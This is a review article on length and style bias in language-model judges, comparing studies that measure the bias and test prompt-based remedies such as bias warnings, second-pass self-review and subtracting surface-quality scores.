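# Reducing length and style bias in language-model judges by changing the prompt

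## How a language-model judge works and how its length and style bias is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that compares or scores answers written by other models or by people. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no single correct answer that an ordinary program could check. Judges make systematic errors. A judge may pick the longer of two answers even when the extra words add nothing, which researchers call length bias or verbosity bias. It may also prefer an answer with headings and bullet points to plain paragraphs with the same content, which they call style bias. Developers can try to reduce these biases without training the judge, by changing only the prompt or the number of calls. They can tell the judge to ignore length and style, ask it to reason before giving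 a verdict, provide a reference answer or a detailed rubric, or have it judge the same pair again in the opposite order.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes on chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Public rankings such as AlpacaEval now depend on judges' verdicts, so a model that writes long, heavily formatted answers can rise in the rankings without answering any better. Judges also label which answer is better, and developers use these preference labels to train new models. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 per GPT-4 label, compared with roughly $0.75 for a human label. But a model trained on labels from a length-biased judge can learn to pad its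 answers.

### What the judge reads and what it returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to judge, C is the context around it (instructions, criteria, examples, earlier conversation), and ⊕ is how the prompt joins the two. P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a letter, a label or a sentence. A remedy without training leaves P_LLM unchanged, but it can alter C, rearrange x, or run the judge twice and combine the results.

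In pairwise comparison, the input x contains a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a typical instruction C, taken from an earlier benchmark. It lists six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with one letter in a fixed format, which a program reads. Longer answers usually have more depth and detail, so even a judge that follows these criteria faithfully has some reason to favour the longer answer.

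Prompts differ in whether they allow a tie. Gu and colleagues describe a two-option form (A or B), a three-option form with a tie, and a four-option form that separates "both good" from "both bad". The set of options affects any measurement of bias, because a judge without a tie option has to pick one answer even when it finds no difference between them.

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, on a scale such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. Zheng and colleagues note that this scales better than pairwise comparison, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950). But they also note that single scores can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

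In single-answer scoring, a judge shows length bias when it gives a padded answer a higher score than the same answer without the padding. Single-answer scoring and comparisons can show different biases. Saito and colleagues cite work on news summaries in which GPT-4 favoured short summaries for faithfulness and coverage, strongly in single-answer scoring but much less in comparisons.

### Separating a bias from a justified preference

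A longer answer often deserves to win. It may cover a case that the shorter one leaves out, and a reader who has asked for installation steps probably wants a numbered list. Saito and colleagues, who borrow their mathematics from fairness research, argue that a judge should take some account of verbosity, whereas a hiring model should take no account of race. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, similarly split a model's win rate into two parts. The first, desirability, covers correctness, toxicity and consistency and does not depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In their controlled experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass.

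Length bias is a preference for a longer or shorter answer that the answer's content does not justify. Style bias is a preference for a certain presentation when the content is the same, such as a formal register, citations or markdown (the plain-text notation that chat programs turn into headings, bullets and bold type). Measuring either bias requires a way to hold content fixed or an outside standard for judging it.

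An expansion pair compares an answer with a padded version of itself. Zheng and colleagues built an early set of these pairs, which they called the "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three models returned a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures had to do with the padding.

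A truncation pair compares a complete answer with a cut version of itself, so the longer answer really is better. Truncation pairs alone cannot reveal a length bias, because a judge that looks only at length and a judge that looks only at quality will both choose the complete answer. They serve instead as a control. A judge that calls every pair a tie would look unbiased on expansion pairs but would be worthless, because it cannot tell apart answers that differ in quality, an ability called resolution. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) therefore interprets the two kinds of pair together. A strong preference for the longer answer on expansion pairs, with near-perfect accuracy on truncation pairs, points to length bias. No preference on expansion pairs, or a mild one for the shorter answer, with the same accuracy on truncation pairs, points to a judge that responds to quality. No preference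 on expansion pairs and about 50% accuracy on truncation pairs would mean that the judge responds to neither length nor completeness.

Human preferences supply the outside standard. If people also choose the markdown version of the same pairs, and just as often, the judge's choice may reflect something useful about the formatting. Saito and colleagues took this route with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful of two. Their measure subtracts one error rate from another:

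P(judge disagrees with the human, when the human chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees with the human, when the human chose the longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning it disagreed with the human label 32.8 percentage points more often on pairs where the person had preferred the shorter conversation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

That asymmetry is large, but it doesn't exactly measure how much more GPT-4 prefers longer answers than people do, because the human raters also leaned towards them. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge picked the longer answer 60% of the time at random. The judge would disagree with people on 60% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 40% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. It would score 0.2 even though it chose longer answers exactly as often as people did. The measure also treats a ten-word difference in length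 the same as a five-hundred-word difference, a limit that Saito and colleagues acknowledge.

Saito and colleagues hold that a judge that labels training data should reproduce human choices, including any human preference for long answers. Someone who wants a judge to measure quality will count that preference as an error in both the humans and the judge. Because these aims differ, agreement with humans (the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label) has to be kept separate from the bias measured on pairs of equal content.

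### The signed bias score

For pairs of equal content Soumik uses a signed bias score:

b = P(verdict for the answer with the feature) − P(verdict for the answer without it)

The feature is greater length in expansion pairs and markdown in style pairs. Ties count in the denominator of both shares but in neither numerator. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the judge favours the feature. A judge that always declared a tie would score 0.

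If the judge compares 50 expansion pairs and picks the longer answer in 30, picks the shorter one in 10 and declares a tie in 10, then b = 30/50 − 10/50 = 0.40.

The same score of 0.40 can come from 35 verdicts for the longer answer and 15 for the shorter with no ties, or from 20 for the longer, none for the shorter and 30 ties. These judges behave rather differently, so a report should give the tie rate along with the score.

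An estimate of b from fifty pairs is also imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of its random variation, is √((p₊ + p₋ − b²)/n), where p₊ and p₋ are the two shares and n is the number of pairs. In the example, the standard error is √((0.80 − 0.16)/50) ≈ 0.11, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.62. The judge is clearly biased, but the size of the bias is uncertain by a factor of about three.

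### MT-Bench and LLMBar

Measuring a judge's agreement with humans requires pairs of answers that people have labelled, and most of these pairs come from two datasets. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up turn, such as a request to rewrite a travel post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The release includes about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of model answers. These are ordinary answers, often close in quality, and people frequently rate them as tied.

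LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues, is a harsher test than MT-Bench. Soumik describes it as 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features that can mislead a judge. A judge that favors surface appeal does badly on these pairs, whereas on MT-Bench humans may also prefer the more superficially attractive answer.

Soumik sampled 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, and counts a tie as a separate verdict, so if people called a pair a tie and the judge picked A, the judge was wrong. This rule makes agreement figures look low. People labeled 97 of the MT-Bench comparisons as ties, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with the plain prompt declared only 12 ties, so it could have matched at most 315 of the 400 labels (79%), and it actually matched 66.0%.

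### Baseline bias in five judges of 2025

*Judging the Judges* appeared in April 2026, but Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, using five models of that time as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.3-70B from Meta. For the baseline, Soumik used a minimal prompt requesting a verdict of A, B or tie, with reasons, in a structured format.

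The controlled pairs start from 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both answers in every expansion and style pair. In the expansion pairs, the base answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The 25 truncation pairs compare a full answer, averaging 485 words, with a version cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of the length. The 50 style pairs present the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and Soumik later added a mirrored copy of each pair with the answers swapped. Averaging over both copies cancels any preference for a position. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would score +1 on the originals, −1 on the mirrored copies and 0 overall.

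| Judge | Length bias (50 expansion pairs) | Accuracy on 25 truncation pairs | Style bias (markdown, both positions) | Agreement with humans on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.40 | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.72 | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.10 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.68 | 58.0% |

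Three of the judges favour the longer answer, and two are close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one out of 50, a difference chance could easily produce. The results table and later parts of the paper contradict one of Soumik's listed main claims, that models generally prefer conciseness and all have negative scores.

In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the intended expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer had more tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the longer one. This is a fair way to measure length preference, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer was the unpadded base answer, so the scores don't measure only a preference for filler.

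Style bias is larger than length bias for every judge except Llama, whose two scores are about equal. Style bias also depends heavily on subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time on mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Each of these figures rests on only 20 judgments, but judges generally favor markdown most on technical material. Soumik grants that headings and code blocks may help readers of such material, which would justify some of the preference.

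Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the style pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 57% of 60 verdicts (one of them 63%, the other 50%) and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Soumik dropped a third volunteer's answers because that person had clicked "Response 1" thirty times in a row. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

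The comparison is slightly inexact because the judges could declare ties and the two people did not. With ties excluded, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time and GPT-4o 57%, the same as the human rate. Two annotators, one of them the investigator, are weak evidence of what people generally prefer. But Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points either way, and both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 would be well above even a human rate of 70%. It is therefore hard to attribute those judges' preference for markdown to good judgment. The human check covers only markdown against prose, and there is no matching study for the expansion pairs.

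Bias and agreement with human labels need to be reported separately, as the last column of the table shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest style bias of the five judges and also the highest agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 has one of the smallest length biases and the lowest agreement. Its low agreement has little to do with length and is due to ties, which it declared on 98 of 400 pairs with the baseline prompt, compared with 12 to 17 for the other judges. The ranking changes on LLMBar, where baseline accuracy ranges from 66.5% for Llama to 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle at 74.0%.

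### Length bias in judges of 2026

The newest measurements come from Lukassen and colleagues in October 2026. They mainly study typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, but they also ran seven ordinary judges on the same prompts: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and five models from 2026. The material comes from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases by Ye and colleagues. For each of 500 math and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers of similar length. Both reach the correct result, but one is clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo then padded an answer with relevant but redundant phrases.

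CALM pads only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues call that test "verbosity" and add a second test that pads the better answer. The two tests give very different results.

| Judge | Accuracy, no padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
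| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that favor the better answer. Padding an answer makes GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, which is the classic length bias, but makes the five 2026 judges less likely to choose it. The median accuracy of these five therefore rises from 0.97 to 0.98 when the worse answer is padded and falls to 0.85 when the better answer is padded. The original CALM test pads only the worse answer, so its results alone would suggest that length no longer affects these judges.

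A judge's verdict can also change when the same prompt is repeated, and Lukassen and colleagues correct for this. They send each original prompt twice and define the excess as the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition minus the share that stay the same after padding. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 99% of verdicts stayed the same on repetition and 80% did when the better answer was padded, an excess of 19 percentage points. The excess for the other four 2026 judges ranges from 10 to 17 points. They count a judge as biased in a test if the entire 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points. By that rule, all five 2026 judges are biased when the better answer is padded, and none is when the worse one is padded.

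These figures are not directly comparable to the signed bias score. Soumik's pairs have equal content, so even a slight bias can decide the verdict. In the CALM pairs, one answer is plainly better, and a judge with a mild bias toward length would still reject a padded bad answer. The near-zero result for padding the worse answer therefore rules out a strong preference for length in the 2026 judges, but not a weak one. GPT-4o, the only judge that both studies tested, is close to neutral in each, with a score of −0.04 in Soumik's study and an excess of 2 to 4 in 100 on the CALM pairs.

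Marking padding down may not be a bias, because the better answer in these pairs is better for being clearer, and padding makes it less clear. In one pair, about the price of a pen, the padded version of the better answer says the magazine is "interestingly enough" priced at exactly half the cost of the book, and the worse answer says "boom, you got the mag price". A reader might reasonably choose either. Lukassen and colleagues collected no human verdicts on the rewritten pairs, so they have no equivalent of Soumik's markdown check.

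The same difficulty affects the study's results on style, where the effects are larger. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 0.97 to 0.30. On a different set of questions, adding an invented citation to the better answer cut it from 0.67 to 0.31, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 0.89. These judges penalize such additions, which may be partly justified for the citations, since they were fake and some were implausible. The study did not test markdown, so it has no 2026 results to compare with Soumik's large markdown scores for 2025 judges.

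The two studies also used different prompts. Soumik's baseline prompt was bare, while Lukassen and colleagues instructed every judge not to let the length of the answers influence the evaluation. They didn't test the judges without that instruction, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 2026 judges' harshness towards padding comes from the models and how much from the instruction.

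## Telling the judge to ignore length and style

A bias warning is a sentence or short paragraph in the prompt that names a bias and tells the judge to ignore it. It takes less compute than any other remedy for a biased judge, adding only a few dozen tokens and requiring no second call. Many evaluation prompts, including the one Lukassen and colleagues used, already contain a warning, which makes its effect hard to measure. Researchers have to run the same judge on the same pairs with and without the warning to isolate its effect.

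### How developers word the instruction

The shortest instruction to ignore length is a single line, such as the one Zheng and colleagues put in the default MT-Bench prompt for pairwise comparison in 2023: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Similar lines cover the order of the answers and the names of the assistants. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) uses "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". Other prompts add a reason. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested one that included the statement that "longer responses are not necessarily better than shorter ones".

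A longer instruction names the bias and describes it. The prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines "VERBOSITY BIAS" as a tendency to favor longer, more detailed answers regardless of correctness. It also warns that "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong" and lists formatting the judge should discount, such as step headers, boxed answers and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics).

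Yin and colleagues warn the judge about length, formatting, fake citations and confident phrasing, and they pair each warning with a rule about the opposite feature. For length, they first tell the judge "Do NOT penalize an answer for being short or concise" and then tell it not to favor an answer for showing more work or using more words. Both rules steer the judge away from the longer answer, and neither forbids marking an answer down for being long, so the pairing does not protect against overcorrection. The formatting warning likewise protects plain answers but not formatted ones.

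*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, goes further and recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. This instruction might suit Llama 3.3-70B, which scored +0.44 for length bias in Soumik's experiments. It suits Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o less well, because both were close to neutral. It could do harm with the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, which already marked down padded versions of good answers.

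### The MT-Bench prompt and the padded lists

The line against length in the MT-Bench prompt did not stop early judges from favoring padded answers. In the padded-list test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Their account of the test does not name the prompt, but they present the one containing this line as their prompt for pairwise comparison, so the judges probably received the instruction. Zheng and colleagues reported no run without the line, so it is unclear whether it helped GPT-4.

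The same prompt also lists "depth" and "level of detail" among the factors the judge should consider. In one published example, about how genetic information passes from DNA to proteins, the padded answer defines transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 called this answer more detailed and comprehensive, and Claude-v1 called it more in-depth. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer. The two weaker judges cited detail, which the prompt had told them to reward, and did not mention length as a reason. A judge can therefore follow the instruction about length literally and still favor padding because it mistakes the padding for detail.

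The job-interview paper also found a length preference that the instruction didn't cover. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, ranked generated interviews after being told to disregard conversation length. A regression of rank on length showed a slight preference for shorter interviews, and the paper concludes that the instruction works. But both judges also preferred interviews with longer individual utterances, and that effect was stronger. The regression only covers judges that had the instruction, so it can't show what they would have preferred without it. The longer utterances may also have been better.

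### A comparison with and without the line

Yang and colleagues did run a judge both ways, on 500 pairs of answers designed to make length misleading. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The wrong answer, averaging 139 tokens, is a worked solution by Gemma-2B, a small model that often fails these problems. The correct answer is only the final number, about two tokens long. A judge scores a point for choosing the number.

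In a control version, the correct answer keeps its working and averages 103 tokens. Yang and colleagues count a judge as biased on an item if it chooses correctly in the control but wrongly once the working is removed. Across eight judges, this happened in 31.3% of cases. The definition excludes problems the judge could not grade in the control, but it does not isolate the effect of length. Removing the working also removes evidence that the answer is right, and a judge might reasonably be less likely to choose an answer without a derivation.

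LLaMA-3.1-70B chose the correct answer in 56.2% of 500 pairs with an ordinary prompt and in 57.6% with an instruction to ignore length. That gain of seven pairs is well within chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues gave the judge feedback from a separate model that they had trained to detect biased verdicts, its accuracy rose to 94.0%. This method requires training, but it shows that most of the more than 200 errors that remained after the prompt change could be corrected.

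Prompting had a similarly small effect on the other biases in the study. It raised the judge's consistency from 0.534 to 0.558 when the order of the answers was changed. Accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.664 when the prompt contained an invented majority opinion, but fell from 0.861 to 0.856 when the wrong options had a more cheerful tone. The judge, LLaMA-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, and a newer one might follow such an instruction better.

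### The October 2026 test of bias warnings

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues at Capital One tested a stronger warning on three newer judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B. They used 500 items for each of seven biases. The length items were the GSM8K pairs from Yang and colleagues. For formatting, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote wrong solutions to other word problems in a polished textbook style and correct ones in plain text. In one item, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The correct answer, 490 pieces of fruit, is in plain text, while the wrong answer, 290, has neat headings and a box around the number.

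The standard prompt already tells the judge to be as objective as possible and "avoid any potential bias", so the experiment measures what a specific warning adds to a general one. The prompt also forbids the judge from explaining its verdict. The table gives the share of items on which the judge chose the correct answer. In the second-pass review, the judge checks its first verdict for the named bias and then decides again.

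| Bias tested | Judge | Standard prompt | Bias warning | Second-pass review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.986 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0.764 | 0.754 | 0.916 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.956 |
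| Fake citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.844 |
| Fake citations | gpt-oss-120b | 0.712 | 0.828 | 0.824 |
| Fake citations | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0.510 | 0.748 | 0.656 |

With the warning, Claude judged six more length items correctly, gpt-oss three fewer and Gemma five fewer, a net loss of two items in 1,500. All three judges did slightly worse on formatting, with a net loss of nine in 1,500. The standard error at an accuracy of 0.95 on 500 items is √(0.95 × 0.05/500) ≈ 0.010, or one percentage point, so none of these six changes is convincingly different from zero. Results also vary a little between runs of the same method. Claude scored 0.986 in one of the paper's experiments and 0.982 in another, using the same kind of review on the same set of length items.

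The abstract says that the warning "yields consistent improvements". Across all seven biases, the warning raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, left one unchanged and lowered seven. Only one of the 13 gains concerns length or formatting. The other 12 concern fake citations, confident phrasing, invented majority opinions, emotional tone and the order of the answers. The claim therefore holds reasonably well for those five biases taken together, but not for the two that concern length and formatting.

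Claude and gpt-oss had little room to improve on length, since they made 30 and 25 errors in 500 with the standard prompt, while Gemma made 118. If we treat Gemma's two runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the effect of the warning runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely even for Gemma, the weakest judge.

The test also favored the warning, because the longer answer is wrong in every length pair and a judge that overcorrected by distrusting long answers would have scored higher. The warning barely changed the scores, so it apparently neither improved judgment nor caused much overcorrection. A high score on these pairs cannot prove that a judge is free of length bias, since a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 1.0.

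The warning clearly worked against fake citations, with gains of 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss and 24 for Gemma. These items come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The wrong answer includes an invented study or institution, while the correct one is plain or casual. The warning tells the judge that fake citations, unverifiable references and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct. However, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that strict instructions of this kind can turn real differences in quality into ties.

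All seven sets measure either accuracy against known correct answers or, for answer order, consistency, so the results don't show whether a warning brings a judge closer to human verdicts on ordinary chat answers. Yin and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to creative writing and open-ended dialogue.

### Asking the judge to review its verdict

In the second-pass review, the judge first gives a verdict under the standard prompt. It then receives the question, both answers, its verdict and a definition of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias affected the verdict and ends with yes or no. Ambiguous cases count as no. In a further call, the judge sees its first verdict and the analysis and makes a final choice. Judging a pair of answers can therefore take three calls instead of one.

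This procedure cut Claude's errors on length from 30 to 7 and Gemma's from 118 to 42. It removed four of gpt-oss's 25, which could be chance. The review also raised all three judges' accuracy on formatting, by 0.8, 2.0 and 4.4 points, whereas the warning had lowered it. Across the seven biases, it improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias.

Yin and colleagues partly separated the effect of naming the bias from the effect of the review itself by repeating the review on Claude with a generic question, whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. On length, Claude scored 0.940 with no review, 0.948 with the generic review and 0.986 when the review named length. The generic review removed four errors, and the review that named length removed 23. A third version, which gave the critic definitions of all seven biases without saying which one applied, scored 0.978. Most of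 the gain on length therefore depended on describing the bias somewhere in the review prompt.

Warning Claude about length before its verdict raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points. A generic review of the verdict raised it by 0.8 points, and a review that named length raised it by 4.6, more than the two smaller gains combined. Claude seems to have needed both a description of the bias and a chance to check a particular verdict against it. This evidence comes from one judge and one set of mathematics problems. The warning prompt also ruled out a written explanation while the review required one, so we can't tell how well a warning would work if the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a single verdict.

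Yin and colleagues conclude that a general self-critique is nearly as effective as one that names the bias. Their results support this better for the other biases than for length. On answer order, the general self-critique scored 0.932 and the one naming the bias scored 0.926. On emotional tone, the scores were 0.902 and 0.898. On formatting, Claude scored 0.976 with no self-critique, 0.974 with the general one and 0.984 with the one naming the bias. The highest of these is only four items above the baseline, so Claude's formatting results are too close to the maximum to show which part of the procedure matters.

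A judge might also stick to its first verdict because it recognizes the verdict as its own. To test this, Yin and colleagues told Claude in some runs that another model had made the choice. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases, so a tendency to favor its own choice does not seem to have lowered Claude's accuracy.

It is less clear that the named review teaches a judge to weigh content properly. Once the review prompt defines verbosity bias, any verdict for the longer answer looks suspicious, and in these pairs every such verdict is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that a detector can exploit this pattern. They trained one version of their detector on yes-or-no labels alone and tested it on rebuilt pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. Its accuracy fell to zero, while a version trained on written reasoning held up. Yin and colleagues did not test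 their review on reversed pairs, so part of its gain may come from simply suspecting long answers.

Gains on constructed pairs may also shrink on other material. The 8-billion-parameter detector from Yang and colleagues raised accuracy on their length pairs by an average of 37 points across eight judges. On the pairs they used from LLMBar, the benchmark of superficially attractive but worse answers, it raised average accuracy only from 0.681 to 0.691, while a 14-billion-parameter detector reached 0.792. The second-pass review has no comparable test on LLMBar or on human-labelled chat answers, so its length scores of 0.92 to 0.99 come from one artificial type of pair.

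Of the 106 fake-citation items that Claude got wrong with the standard prompt, the simple warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. One item concerned a paper in *The Lancet* that supposedly confirmed a link between vaccination and autism. Claude noted in its review that the paper was fraudulent, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly. In the review, the judge checks whether a bias caused its verdict, and it can decide that none did while still choosing a false answer.

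### Informal essays under an explicit instruction

Style also includes register, or how formal the writing is. In March 2026, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested it with single-answer scoring in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

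The grading prompt told both models to disregard grammar, spelling, punctuation and writing style, and added "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English." Essays in informal language still lost an average of 1.90 points with LLaMA and 1.20 with Qwen. Essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.90 points, and those with grammar errors lost 0.60 and 0.30. The penalty for informal essays was also very uniform. With LLaMA, the average loss was 4.25 times the standard deviation, which was therefore less than half a point, so nearly every informal essay lost about two points.

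Scores barely changed in mathematics and programming. The only statistically significant change outside the essays was a loss of 0.40 points in mathematics, when Qwen graded answers with non-native phrasing. A solution to an equation is right or wrong however casually the student explains it, and the models could grade it on that basis, whereas an essay grade depends on a broader judgment of argument and evidence. Informal rewriting may also make an argument less precise, so some of the lost points may reflect content.

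Jadhav and colleagues call this a failure of prompt-based debiasing. They showed that the bias remains despite the instruction, but not whether the instruction had any effect, because the models were given it for every answer they graded. Without it, LLaMA might have taken off three points instead of 1.90, or the same 1.90. The models' grades correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.32 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen, and again there was no test without the instruction to show how it affected that agreement.

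### Scoring surface quality and subtracting it

An older approach asks the judge to measure surface quality instead of ignoring it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, had GPT-4 score each answer twice, once with a normal evaluation prompt and once with a prompt about superficial attributes such as fluency and verbosity. They then combined the scores as

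P̂(A|I) = N(P(A|I)) − α N(Q(A|I))

where I is the instruction, A is the answer, P is the ordinary score, Q is the score for surface quality, and N puts both on a common scale. The factor α sets how much surface quality to subtract. Suppose that, after rescaling, a polished answer to the wrong question scores 0.8 overall and 0.9 for surface quality, while a plain answer to the right question scores 0.6 and 0.3. With α = 0.5, the polished answer ends at 0.35 and the plain one at 0.45, so the verdict changes.

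Zhou and colleagues tried three versions of the surface prompt on LLMBar. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points on the four adversarial subsets, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, but fell from 88.0% to between 82.0% and 83.5% on the subset of ordinary answers. LLMBar contains only 419 pairs across the five subsets, so a five-point change in one subset could be due to chance. The gains are more convincing because they appear in all four adversarial subsets with all three prompts.

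The loss on ordinary answers may occur because people also like detailed, fluent and formal answers, which is why Zhou and colleagues consider it unreasonable to remove these qualities entirely from the evaluation. When they raised α above about 0.8, accuracy fell on both the adversarial and the ordinary pairs. A developer can adjust α, whereas an instruction to ignore style has no such setting. But choosing α requires labelled pairs, and the best value may differ for another judge.

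### Why the warning does so little against length

Yin and colleagues suggest that judges have learned about biases but use this knowledge only when something makes the bias salient. That explains the result for fake citations, but not why Gemma made 123 errors on length after a warning in capitals, five more than before. They add that the reminder has to come at the right moment, and that a fixed alert is not enough for biases that depend on content, such as length and formatting. Claude's gain from the named review is consistent with this addition, but the review also added written reasoning and another decision, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of salience or timing.

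Jadhav and colleagues propose that the bias lies too deep in the model's weights for instructions to fully reach, but they did not examine the weights. Related evidence comes from reward models, which score answers during the training of other models and do not follow a judging prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares ordinary reward models with "nulled" versions designed to reduce such biases. Nulling raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% on pairs in which the verbose answer was correct, and hardly changed it on pairs in which the concise answer was correct. So changing the model itself can reduce a length preference, in this case one against long answers, but this does not rule out that a prompt could do the same in a judge.

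Other researchers trace the preference to training. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) proposes that a model trained to produce fluent, verbose text will also prefer such text when it judges. Zhou and colleagues attribute the preference to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. As evidence, they report that subtracting the probabilities of a pre-trained model raised average accuracy on LLMBar from 48.9% to 67.0%. This gain is far larger than the one from the surface prompts, but the two are not comparable because the subtraction was tested on text-davinci-003, a much weaker judge than the GPT-4 used with the prompts. Even if the bias does come from training, that would not explain why a judge cannot set it aside when told to.

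Conflicting criteria may be part of the problem in prompts like MT-Bench's, where the judge must reward detail and disregard length. But they cannot be the whole problem, because Yin and colleagues' length warning also had almost no effect. They told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct, and did not ask it to reward depth or detail.

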